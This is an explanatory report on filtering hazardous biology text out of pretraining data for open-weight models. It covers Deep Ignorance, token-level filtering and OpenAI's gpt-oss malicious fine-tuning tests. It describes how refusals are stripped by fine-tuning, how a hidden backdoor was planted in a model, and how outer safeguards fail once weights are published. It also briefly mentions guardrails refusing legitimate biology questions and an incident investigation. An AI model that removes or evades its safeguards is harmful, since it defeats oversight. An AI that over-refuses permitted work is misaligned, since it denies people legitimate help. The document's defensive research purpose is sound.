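# Pretraining data filtering as a safeguard for open-weight AI models

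## Which safeguards remain after a model's weights are published

Pretraining data filtering means removing text on a hazardous subject from the data that an AI model learns from, so that the model never acquires the knowledge. It is of interest mainly for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Closed-weight models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, stay on computers that the developer or a licensed host controls, and people can use them only through an online service. Most of the protections that AI companies have built against misuse depend on that control and stop working once a company publishes the model's files. Filtering still has an effect after publication because any downloaded copy starts with the same gaps in its knowledge. Most of the research concerns biology, particularly the fear that a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

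### Knowing and being willing to say

A model consists mostly of its weights, billions of numbers that training gradually adjusts and that together store what the model has learned. Once a company publishes them, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without any further contact with the company. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compares a model to a helper. He says some companies control your dealings with the helper, while others let you take it home and do what you want with it.

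Developers set the weights in stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, and picks up facts and skills as it does. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the main experimental study of data filtering, used 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) to train even a research-sized model. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a much smaller set of data, for instance to make it answer questions politely or write in a company's house style. Refusal training is a kind of fine-tuning that trains the model to decline harmful requests.

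Pretraining a leading model takes a data centre, but fine-tuning a small one can take so little that somebody who could never have built a model can still change one. The security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented graphics processor to plant a hidden malicious behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*.

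That matters because refusal training changes what a model will say but leaves most of its knowledge in place. O'Brien and colleagues cite Jain and colleagues (2023), who found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's existing capabilities, and that a little more fine-tuning can revive a capability that seemed lost. *BioRefusalAudit* (2026), a project to measure how deep a model's refusals go, starts from a related finding by Qi and colleagues (2024) that safety training often affects only the first few tokens of an answer. If that is right, a refusal is weak evidence that the model lacks the information. This weakness is tolerable in a hosted model because users can attack the refusal only by rewording their requests, which the company can watch for, whereas a user who has the weights can retrain the model.

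### What publication takes away

The safeguards around a hosted model all require the developer to stand between the user and the model. The table shows what each safeguard needs and what happens to it when copies of the model run on other people's machines.

| Safeguard | What it needs from the developer | Why it fails on a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment classifier (a separate model that screens requests and answers) | Every request and answer passes through the developer's servers | The user runs the weights without the classifier |
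| Monitoring | Records of use, and people or software to search them for suspicious patterns | The records, if any exist, stay on the user's machine |
| Account bans | Accounts, and a service from which to exclude their holders | Running the model requires no account |
| Identity checks | A gate in front of the model or its riskier functions | One approved downloader can pass the files to anybody |
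| Later patches | Control over the version that everybody uses | Old copies keep working, and the user decides whether to update |
| Withdrawal | The ability to switch the service off | The developer cannot reach copies that others have saved |

These outer layers appear to provide much of the protection in hosted systems, at least in biology. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tests whether AI agents can tell dangerous biological tasks from legitimate ones. Most of the refusals came from filters that the providers run around their models. The pattern of refusals suggested that the filters responded more to alarming wording than to the biological risk, and some models identified deeper hazards through their own reasoning when no filter had stopped the request first. People who download a model's published weights do not get the provider's filters. Consistent with this, SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity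 Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* used a different test of refusals and found the strongest guardrails in a handful of highly capable closed-weight models.

This caution inconveniences legitimate users. One complaint in Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* is that even simple biology questions cause Anthropic's Fable model to push the user onto a less powerful one. A provider that hosts its model can at least adjust such a rule the following week if it turns out to be too strict or too lax.

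Monitoring, bans and patches also reinforce one another. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". According to CBS News, the company banned the accounts, reported them, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. It could take these steps only because the conversations took place on a system it oversees. If the same people had run an open-weight model at home, its developer would probably never have known.

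Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, emphasizes the points in the last two rows of the table. *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (Axios, 2026) reports his argument that increasingly capable open-weight models become harder to control because nobody can revoke or update the weights after release. Nvidia responds that people can misuse any powerful technology and that the risks "are not unique to open systems". Nvidia is right about the risks, but its response doesn't address Amodei's point about remedies. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. In the text Microsoft published, the signatories also acknowledge that open weights "carry real and distinct risks" after release.

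### What travels with the files

Refusal training remains after publication because it is stored in the weights, but it is easy to undo. According to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, a team led by the university and the non-profit FAR.AI tested 21 of the most popular open-weight language models and could tamper with the protections of every one. Developers have tried to build refusals that resist retraining, but O'Brien and colleagues reviewed those attempts and concluded that several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer consistently undo them. A step is a single update of the weights, so this takes little work. OpenAI assumed others would do this to gpt-oss, its open-weight model, so it trained the refusals out itself before release to see how the model would behave without them.

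Most people who want a model without refusals can download one instead of removing the refusals themselves. Hugging Face, the main public library of models, lists more than 8,000 entries under the search term "abliterated", which means that a model's refusals have been stripped out. Peter Garraghan, founder of the security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has such a version. The skill needed to tamper with a model is also unlikely to remain much of an obstacle. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* points out that AI companies are trying to build models that can automate AI research, which includes the engineering needed to defeat a safeguard. An attacker with such a model would be limited mainly by cost.

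Published weights can also come with licence terms in a text file. These can forbid weapons work or require anyone who redistributes the model to pass on the same conditions, and a hospital or bank with lawyers will take them seriously. But a developer who cannot see how people use the model will seldom learn of a breach, and cannot respond by cutting off access. The risk of being sued for breach of contract is also unlikely to deter someone planning a mass killing.

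The third safeguard is what the model does not know. Removing a model's refusals cannot release information that its weights never held. An attacker has to supply that information, either by finding hazardous text and training the model on it or by giving the model documents while it runs, and both take some knowledge of what to look for. O'Brien and colleagues proposed filtering for this reason, and their filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining, far more than refusals do. Missing knowledge has limits as a safeguard, but it is the only one of the three that an attacker needs information from outside the published files to defeat.

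### How much the loss matters for biosecurity

In 2026 the think tank RAND studied how losing these safeguards could affect the risk from biological weapons. Steph Guerra, a molecular biologist who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, and her team evaluated several open-weight models and found their capabilities "quite comparable" to those of the most advanced models. She said removing the safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost", and concludes that many capable actors could obtain a strong open-weight model and make it stop refusing.

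Other observers see a wider gap between open and closed models. Semafor's columnist found Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, unimpressive in real use, and thought that open Chinese models do not yet appear capable enough to do much damage. Moonshot itself says that K3 trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The disagreement may matter less than it seems. O'Brien and colleagues, citing earlier estimates, say that open models lag by six to twelve months. If that is roughly right, a capability that a hosted service restricts with classifiers this year could be free to download next year.

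Guerra cautions that getting information out of a model is only one small step towards an attack. An attacker would still have to obtain materials, then design, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. Researchers have no good way to test how much AI adds across all these steps, so they rely on what she calls "snapshots" of some of them. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), she said that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed" in biology. The Belfer Center at Harvard also counts laboratories, trained staff and specialised equipment among the remaining barriers, though it judges that these physical bottlenecks are weakening. RAND's result is therefore strong evidence that refusals on open-weight models give little protection, but much weaker evidence about how likely an attack is.

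The value of these safeguards also depends on who the attacker is. In August, RAND (2026) presented a defence strategy of nine measures, including safeguards for open models, screening of customers who order biological materials, and rapid response to outbreaks. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone individual with little expertise. A state programme or a well-funded group can work around such barriers, so the strategy relies more on detection and deterrence against them. On this view, leaving knowledge out of a model mainly defends against people who could not easily find and assemble it themselves. Guerra would ideally like open models to have safeguards that resist tampering, but she doubts that anyone will achieve this and adds that closed models are not tamper-free either.

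### When another company hosts the model

Some of the protection that the table lists as lost remains, because many people use open-weight models through a cloud service or an employer's internal system instead of downloading them. Whoever hosts the model can screen requests, keep records and close accounts, as the developer could when it controlled access.

Microsoft and NVIDIA wrote joint guidance in October 2026 for organisations that run open-weight models. According to Help Net Security, the guidance is based on the premise that closed models frequently come with guardrails and security monitoring from the provider, whereas open-weight models often come as bare files, so the organisation running them may have to supply the controls. The two companies recommend input filtering, output moderation, access restrictions, rate limits, and human oversight. They prefer such layered controls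 partly because a host can change a filter quickly, while retraining a model and redistributing its weights may lag behind a new threat.

They also advise organisations to check the models they receive. Fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its safeguards without affecting its performance on ordinary tasks, so a copy that has passed between several parties may have lost its safeguards without any visible sign. Testing a model's behaviour cannot establish where it came from, so Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend cryptographic signatures, which confirm that a file matches the one the developer published.

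This is sensible advice for well-meaning companies, and it probably covers a large share of everyday use. But it does little about the case that worries biosecurity researchers, because the controls bind only a host's customers and employees. Someone who wants help with a weapon can download the same model and run it without the controls. The guidance itself describes provider-run safeguards as "no longer universally enforceable".

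### The choices left to a developer

A developer can keep every safeguard in the table by withholding a capable new model's weights, but this gives up the real benefits of openness. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, the guardrails on leading closed models misclassified Hugging Face's investigation as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead. The signatories of the July letter argue from such cases that defenders need models as good as the attackers have. Amodei doubts the broader claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and thinks the opposite "at least as likely". One participant in the discussion of *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* guessed that sufficiently capable open models would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage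 points; another thought the figure too low. These are guesses, but if such a pandemic killed 30 million people, as the first participant estimates COVID-19 did, even the lower one implies about 30,000 expected deaths a year.

Releasing a weaker model is a common compromise. The US government agency NTIA observed in 2024 that Meta, Google, Microsoft and others published weights, though not always those of their most advanced models. A generally weaker model is also worse at harmless tasks, which make up the vast majority of tasks.

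A developer can also release the full model and accept the risk. This is easier to defend if the developer has first measured the risk with tests that account for tampering. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four evaluation practices suited to open weights and reviewed 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four, and most met none. Many developers seem to have accepted the risk without measuring it in these ways.

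The remaining option is to publish a strong model that lacks the one dangerous capability. This promises the most benefit for the least sacrifice, but the developer has to commit to it early. Once a model has learned the dangerous knowledge in pretraining, later methods mostly hide it, so the surest way to keep it out is to remove the hazardous documents, a small part of the training text, before training starts.

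## How hazardous material is filtered out of training data

To remove hazardous documents before training, developers must first find them, and a pretraining dataset is far too large for people to read. O'Brien and colleagues had 409,935,485 web documents to search. Several large developers have said they filter for safety, but O'Brien and colleagues found none that had explained precisely what it removed, how, or with what effect. Their study is therefore the fullest public account of how filtering works in practice.

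### Defining the target

A filter needs examples of what to remove. O'Brien and colleagues took theirs from WMDP-Bio, part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of public tests that Li and colleagues released in 2024. Subject experts wrote WMDP-Bio's 1,273 multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is close to weapons work but harmless in itself. One question is about which viral vector transfers genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells. A model that can answer many of these questions probably has some of the background that weapons work would draw on, so the score is an indirect measure of knowledge too sensitive to publish in a test.

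The WMDP test comes with two collections of biomedical papers: a forget set of 24,453 papers on the subjects of the questions, which the model is meant not to learn, and a retain set of 66,360 papers on general biology, which it is meant to keep. Good labels of this kind are expensive. Li and colleagues reported spending over $200,000 on the datasets and tests.

A model can also score above chance on WMDP-Bio without the knowledge it is meant to test. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, against 25% for guessing. O'Brien and colleagues removed 405 questions that three other language models all answered correctly from the answer options alone, leaving 868. They also used a cloze version, in which the model rates each answer separately and so cannot compare the options. Without these corrections, a filtered model that was only exploiting such shortcuts could appear to have kept the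 hazardous knowledge.

### The blocklist and the classifier

The pipeline starts with a keyword blocklist. O'Brien and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model from Meta, list scientific terms from forget-set papers that seldom appear in ordinary writing. The model then checked whether each term, on its own, was relevant to biological risk. The researchers also discarded terms common across biology, which left 6,178. The list ranges from "filoviruses", the family that includes Ebola, to everyday laboratory vocabulary such as "bioinformatics".

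The blocklist flags any document that contains at least two of these terms. This is a text search that needs no AI model, so it takes very little computation. The 91.58% of pretraining documents that it didn't flag went straight into the training set. The blocklist flagged about 98% of the hazardous documents in a labelled set held out for testing, but when the test documents included ordinary web pages, more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

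A classifier then examines the flagged documents. O'Brien and colleagues used ModernBERT-Large, a small language model for analysing text, and trained it on 198,184 documents, about a third of them hazardous by the study's labels. The forget set consists of scientific papers, but the same information might appear on the web in a lecture or a news story, so the researchers had a Llama model rewrite papers as lectures, articles and exams. They also added about 75,000 web documents that the blocklist had flagged and Llama had labelled.

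The classifier gives each part of a document a probability of being hazardous, and the pipeline removes the whole document if any part scores above a threshold. O'Brien and colleagues set the threshold at 0.0105, just over 1%, because they preferred losing harmless text to letting hazardous text through. With a threshold of 0.5, the two stages together removed only 0.94% of pretraining documents.

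Building the classifier and running both filtering stages over the whole training set took 0.83% as much computation as training the model. Llama models used about two thirds of that computation to write and label examples. That part need not grow with the size of the training set, so the percentage could well be lower for a larger model. The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 processors. O'Brien and colleagues reported the same pipeline and figures when they published the study at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

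### Strong and weak filters

A developer can choose how much of the pipeline to use at each stage of training. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on another 50 billion in an annealing phase, the last stretch of pretraining, when developers raise the share of high-quality and specialised text. Their strong filter used the blocklist alone in both phases and removed every document it flagged. Their weak filter did the same with the web text but sent flagged annealing documents to the classifier, which decided whether to remove them. They also tried using the classifier in both phases.

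| Filter | Web text (500 billion tokens) | Annealing text (50 billion tokens) | WMDP-Bio, 868 questions | WMDP-Bio, cloze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing removed | Nothing removed | 43.0% | 36.3% |
| Strong | Blocklist removes 8.42% of documents | Blocklist removes 9.36% | 35.4% | 24.4% |
| Weak | Blocklist removes 8.42% | Blocklist and classifier remove 4.96% | 34.0% | 26.8% |
| Classifier in both phases | Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% |

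With every filter, the model scored close to the 25% expected from guessing on the cloze version, so it showed almost no knowledge of the subject. The scores differed much less than the amounts of text the filters removed. Keeping the documents that the classifier labels harmless therefore seems to weaken protection only slightly, at least in a model of 6.9 billion parameters. However, the unfiltered model scored only 43%, so there was not much knowledge for the filters to suppress.

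Filtering also leaves less text to train on, so O'Brien and colleagues repeated a little of the remaining text to train every model on the same 550 billion tokens. For the weak filter, they replaced the text removed from the annealing data with documents that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had approved. This kept the share of scientific text about the same. Otherwise, a lower score might have reflected only less training on science.

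O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information, hoping that a model with wrong beliefs about pathogens would be harder to retrain than one with none. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the forget papers with invented facts, then mixed the results into the annealing data. This didn't convincingly improve on filtering alone, and the false papers often raised the test scores. The researchers suspect that even false text about biology helped the model exploit patterns in the questions. A milder alternative to removal is downsampling, or showing the model less of a subject, as OpenAI did with biology data for gpt-oss.

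In a random sample of what the weak filter had removed from the annealing data, the researchers found plausible targets, such as virology papers, but also a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament that ended early because of COVID-19, a news story about oil prices during the pandemic, and a programmer's question about protecting software from copying. Most of the documents removed from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, were probably harmless. The filter also made errors on translation exercises, perhaps because the classifier had learned only from English text.

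O'Brien and colleagues concede that their false-positive rate is probably high, but they say in their summary of the study that the results led them to see removing too little as a more common concern than removing too much. The blocklist discarded nearly a tenth of the data with little effect on most tests of general ability.

### A worked example

O'Brien and colleagues did not measure how accurately their filters sorted the real training data, because labelling enough of it would have been a huge task. An invented example shows how the two stages affect each other. Suppose a developer filters 1,000,000 web documents and the blocklist flags 84,200 of them, the 8.42% that O'Brien and colleagues observed. Every other rate in the example is assumed:

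- 0.5% of the documents, or 5,000, are hazardous.
- The blocklist flags 95% of the hazardous documents, or 4,750. This is below the 98% it managed on labelled documents, since the web is more varied.
- The classifier catches 90% of the hazardous documents that reach it.
- The classifier wrongly flags 5% of the harmless documents that reach it.

The flagged pile then contains 4,750 hazardous documents and 79,450 harmless ones. The classifier removes 4,275 of the hazardous documents and about 3,970 of the harmless ones. It lets 475 hazardous documents through, and the blocklist had already missed 250, so 725 stay in the training set.

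| | Documents removed | Harmless documents removed | Hazardous documents left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist alone | 84,200 | 79,450 | 250 |
| Blocklist and classifier | about 8,250 | about 3,970 | 725 |

Adding the classifier saves roughly 160 harmless documents for each extra hazardous one it lets through. Even so, about half of the documents it removes are harmless. It wrongly removes only a small share of harmless documents, but the flagged documents include nearly 17 harmless ones for every hazardous one. If hazardous documents were ten times rarer and the other rates stayed the same, about nine in ten removals would be mistakes.

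At the same rate, a collection of 410 million documents would still contain almost 300,000 hazardous ones after filtering. That may be tolerable if a model learns a fact only after many exposures to it. The near-chance cloze scores suggest that a 6.9-billion-parameter model learns little from whatever the real filters missed, but a larger model might learn more from the same documents.

### Removing tokens instead of documents

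Filters waste some harmless text by discarding a whole document because of a few sentences. They also make the opposite error, keeping a mostly harmless document that contains a short hazardous passage. Models can learn from such passages. For example, OpenAI's GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French, apparently from French phrases quoted in its English training documents.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens rather than whole documents. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a harmless substitute. Medicine was the forget domain, and everything else, including the closely related subject of biology, was the retain domain. Filtering whole documents would be imprecise on this data, because only about 23% of the training documents contained no medical tokens,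 and only about half of the tokens were medical in the documents that a document-level classifier labelled medical.

Researchers have tested two ways of filtering a token. Normally the training program adjusts the model's weights according to how wrong each prediction was. With loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens as context, but the program makes no adjustment for its predictions of them. With removal, the program also replaces each medical token with a blank placeholder, so the model never sees it. Masking keeps sentences intact, but the model may learn something from the medical words it reads. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

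Both methods need a classifier that judges each token in context, since "virus" may refer to an infection or a computer program. Because labelling tokens by hand would be impractical, Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They chose 600 features related to medicine in an existing Google model and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. They used the labels to train a much smaller classifier, which was practical to run on the full training set.

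To compare the approaches, they trained models of 521 million parameters with filters that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For any given loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced biology ability less than document filtering did.

They then trained models of different sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and measured the effect as compute slowdown. The measure starts from the filtered model's loss on medical text, which is a score for how badly it predicts that text. Compute slowdown is the compute that an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss, divided by the compute that the filtered model used:

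compute slowdown = C(unfiltered) / C(filtered)

An unfiltered model learns medicine faster than a filtered one, so an effective filter makes this ratio much smaller than 1. Rathi and Radford report the inverse, so their 7,000-fold slowdown means that an unfiltered model could learn to predict medical text equally well with one seven-thousandth of the compute.

Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew, and token filtering worked better than document filtering at every size. For the largest model, removing tokens produced a slowdown of more than 7,000 times, compared with about 30 times for removing documents. The larger figure is probably less precise than it looks, because it seems to rely on extrapolation. One seven-thousandth of the largest model's compute appears to be less than the smallest model in the series used. The gap between the two methods is so wide that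 this hardly affects the comparison.

Loss also makes filtering look more effective than it is, because masking acts on it directly. Rathi and Radford therefore also tested their 1.8-billion-parameter models on ordinary questions. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing. Token filtering lowered biology scores slightly and left other subjects unaffected. In free answers to common health questions, the token-filtered models were correct at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, and one of them attributed botulism to bullying and social media.

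The models also withstood some retraining. At the largest size, an attacker needed about 13 times as much medical text to restore a model trained with token removal as to restore one treated with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal response to a subject. The factor was 3 for loss masking and 1.5 for document filtering. However, larger models needed less retraining to recover, relative to their pretraining compute, although the decline was steepest for RMU.

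Token removal also made models easier to control, although a filtered model might be expected not to recognise the questions it ought to refuse. After the same refusal training, token-filtered models declined health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and did not refuse noticeably more ordinary requests. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that token-filtered models learn to separate familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones, which would let them refuse all medical questions but not tell acceptable ones from unacceptable ones.

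Token filtering depends heavily on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford deliberately corrupted some of the labels, even a small rise in the error rate made the filter much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by filtering more aggressively and training a larger model, which can still learn harmless subjects from the remaining text. However, stricter filtering still reduced performance in all areas. Modular training, which confines hazardous knowledge to a separable part of the model, may be less sensitive to labeling errors.

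Rathi and Radford also warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. Their largest model is small by current standards, and medicine is a much broader subject than anything a developer would want to remove for safety, so their figures don't predict how well a biosecurity filter would work on a leading model.

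### Filtering the later stages of training

If a developer filters only the main body of web text, hazardous knowledge can still enter through several other sources. The most obvious is the annealing data, which is used in a short final phase of training and contains more of the scientific text that biology filters are designed to catch. About 30% of the tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' annealing mixture were academic text, and most of the documents their filters removed from it came from a collection of scientific papers.

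Filtering is much less effective when it starts late in training. Rathi and Radford varied when in training they began to mask medical tokens, and found that waiting until 40% of the way through made filtering about ten times less effective. By then the model had already learned much of what the filter was meant to withhold.

Fine-tuning data also needs filtering. In a side experiment, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 98,764 multiple-choice documents to check whether the filtered ones did poorly only because the format was unfamiliar. They ran the blocklist over these documents first, since exam questions could have taught the missing biology. The filtered model stayed well behind the unfiltered one, which suggests that it lacked the knowledge.

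Text generated by other models is a source of hazardous material that is easier to overlook. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on a teacher model's outputs, and many training sets now include questions and answers written by a language model. O'Brien and colleagues' annealing mixture included Camel, a small collection of such text, and most of the removed Camel documents they saw dealt with biology close to the filter's target. A teacher trained on hazardous papers can restate their contents in new wording. Removing the teacher's knowledge seems to prevent this. Rathi and Radford cite Lee and colleagues (2025), who made a teacher unlearn a subject, trained a new model from scratch on its outputs, and got results comparable to training on harmless data alone. A developer therefore has to filter a teacher's outputs or choose a teacher that lacks the knowledge.

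### What a classifier cannot decide

A classifier learns to imitate its labels, so someone has to decide what the labels should be. O'Brien and colleagues say they did not try to settle which biology content is acceptable, and they adopted the boundary in WMDP-Bio. That is reasonable for an experiment, but it doesn't solve a developer's hardest problem, which is deciding where the boundary should be.

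The removed documents show how difficult filtering is. They included a paper on whether infections contribute to Crohn's disease, a study of blood cells from patients with hepatitis B, and an encyclopedia entry about combining antibiotics against resistant bacteria. A hospital would want a model that can answer questions about these topics, but a biosecurity specialist might accept losing some of this material to keep out related work on how pathogens evade treatment. The same knowledge can help people treat disease or cause harm, and a classifier can't determine from the text who will use it. Filtering is somewhat easier for developers of models that read genetic code, because they can exclude viral sequences by the name of the virus.

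Even a harmless subject has no natural boundary. Rathi and Radford counted virology and neurology as medicine but left out epidemiology, psychiatry and pregnancy, mainly because of the topics covered by the exams they planned to use. Someone building a filter for another purpose could justify quite different choices. A more accurate classifier would follow the chosen boundary more closely but would not help decide where to put it.

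Choosing the threshold also takes judgement. In the worked example, a looser threshold keeps about 160 more harmless documents for each extra hazardous one it lets through. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the hazardous document could do and how useful the harmless ones are. A developer might give up the 160 to remove a missing step in making a pathogen more transmissible, but the loss would be hard to justify if the hazardous document only repeated textbook virology.

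A classifier can also miss text that contributes to the ability a developer wants to prevent. Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier detects medical knowledge, but some text improves a model's medical ability without containing any. In biology, text that teaches general experimental design or troubleshooting might help an attacker as much as a paper on viruses, and no developer would remove all such text.

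Filtering also works better for some targets than others. When other researchers removed toxic and generally harmful text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, and fails for broad tendencies, such as rudeness or compliance with harmful requests, which a model can show without special knowledge. They tested small models from one of those studies and found results consistent with this, but they caution against assuming the same holds for large models.

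## What OpenAI did for gpt-oss and what its tests showed

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models trained on partly filtered data. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, said he wanted to "get AI into the hands of the most people possible", Fortune (2025) reported. According to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*, Altman announced the release in March, and in July OpenAI postponed it indefinitely because of security concerns.

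The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, has 117 billion parameters and fits on a single data-centre graphics processor, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the technical document released with the models. The smaller one, gpt-oss-20b, needs only 16 gigabytes of memory.

The gpt-oss release is a useful case because gpt-oss-120b has about 17 times as many parameters as the research models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data, and OpenAI published some evidence on whether its data measures made a difference.

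### Two changes to the biology data

OpenAI trained gpt-oss on trillions of tokens of text, with an emphasis on science, mathematics and coding. To keep out hazardous material, it reused the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear filters it had built for GPT-4o, a closed-weight model. It also downsampled several biology datasets by a factor of about two. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a companion study by OpenAI staff, reports the downsampling, which the model card leaves out.

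Downsampling reduces the amount of biology text in general, most of it harmless, and may have little effect on what a model learns. If a fact appears in a hundred documents and the developer drops half of them at random, the model still trains on about fifty that contain it. Only facts that appear in one or two documents are likely to disappear.

It is also unclear how much biology data OpenAI removed. Wallace and colleagues write in one place that OpenAI downsampled "several" biology datasets, and in another that gpt-oss had half as much biology-related pretraining data as a comparable model. If OpenAI halved only certain datasets, the total probably fell by less than half, because web pages and other datasets contain biology too.

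OpenAI disclosed even less about the filters. Kyle O'Brien, the lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, commented on this under *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model (GPT-oss-120b)*, a post by Ryan Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research. O'Brien was glad that OpenAI acknowledged filtering as one of its safety measures. But he found it difficult to draw strong conclusions, because OpenAI hadn't said how much effort it had put in, how much data it had removed or how sophisticated its pipeline was. He expected that a company could share far more without giving away trade secrets. Although he studies filtering, he hadn't known that OpenAI filtered the data for GPT-4o, and he found it interesting that the company was using the same filters a year later.

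OpenAI gave no error rates for the filters, so outsiders cannot tell how much hazardous text the filters missed. It also did not say whether it applied them to the data for the later stages of training.

### The attack that OpenAI simulated

OpenAI retrained gpt-oss as an attacker might, to estimate the worst that someone could do with the model after its release. Wallace and colleagues call this test malicious fine-tuning. Before then, developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests.

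OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good software for further training, the ability to collect relevant data and a seven-figure computing budget in US dollars. It assumed that this attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. That assumption depends more on expertise than on computing costs. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours of processor time, which would cost about $4.2 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. An attacker near the top of that budget could afford this, but would also need the data, the staff and money for failed experiments.

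The retraining had two aims. The first was to stop the model from refusing unsafe requests, which OpenAI did by rewarding it for complying. Refusals fell close to 0%, and the model kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. This agrees with the earlier research, which found that refusals only weakly protect a downloaded model.

The other aim was to make the model as capable as possible in a dangerous field. For biology, OpenAI trained it to search the web more effectively and to work through specialist tasks. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of the training material probably takes more expertise than a novice has, so the retrained model helps estimate an upper limit on what a novice could get from gpt-oss. They described the method only in outline and did not release the retrained weights.

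OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to check the method: METR (which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities), SecureBio, and Daniel Kang, an independent expert. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers had marked as most urgent. As a result, OpenAI added training data on faulty laboratory procedures and a new test whose questions the model could not have seen online. The recommendations that OpenAI described concerned the imagined attacker, the tests and how OpenAI ran them, not the quality of the data filter.

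OpenAI called this a step towards new safety standards for open-weight models in its launch announcement, *Introducing gpt-oss*. The description fits the retraining test, which is far more informative than a refusal rate, but OpenAI set no comparable standard for describing a data filter.

### How the retrained model scored

Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained gpt-oss-120b with a no-refusal version of o3, a strong closed-weight model from OpenAI, and with three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The four main biology tests cover knowledge and skills that might matter in making a weapon, though most of the questions are harmless in themselves. OpenAI built some of the tests with the biosecurity company Gryphon Scientific.

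| Test | What it covers | Expert score | Retrained gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about five stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts, below o3, level with the three open models |
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on know-how that is seldom written down | 63% for a strong individual, 80% for the experts' most common answers | One point above o3, level with Kimi K2 |
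| ProtocolQA | Errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% for the median expert | Below the experts and o3, slightly above DeepSeek |
| TroubleshootingBench | Errors in unpublished procedures that scientists have used themselves | 36.4% for a strong individual | Below the experts and o3, clearly above the open models |

The retrained model did worse than o3 on three of the four tests. It was good at answering written questions but noticeably worse at working out why an experiment had failed, even after extra training on that task. This is somewhat reassuring because someone trying to make a pathogen would presumably run into many failed experiments. In OpenAI's model card, which covers a slightly later version of gpt-oss, o3 also scored higher on the fourth test, Tacit Knowledge.

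The gap was smaller on SecureBio's tests, which cover work with particular pathogens, molecular biology methods, virology troubleshooting and questions that only a few specialists can answer. On average, the retrained gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 percentage points above DeepSeek R1-0528 when DeepSeek could also search the web. In a wider assessment that included design tasks and attempts by its staff to get harmful help, SecureBio still rated gpt-oss below o3 in reliability and depth.

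The comparison with other open models was slightly unfair. Wallace and colleagues maliciously fine-tuned only gpt-oss, and in their internal tests they ran the three Chinese models without web access. Those models would probably have scored higher with the same treatment. This strengthens OpenAI's conclusion, because if another open model matches the fine-tuned gpt-oss even without that treatment, gpt-oss is unlikely to add much to what attackers already have.

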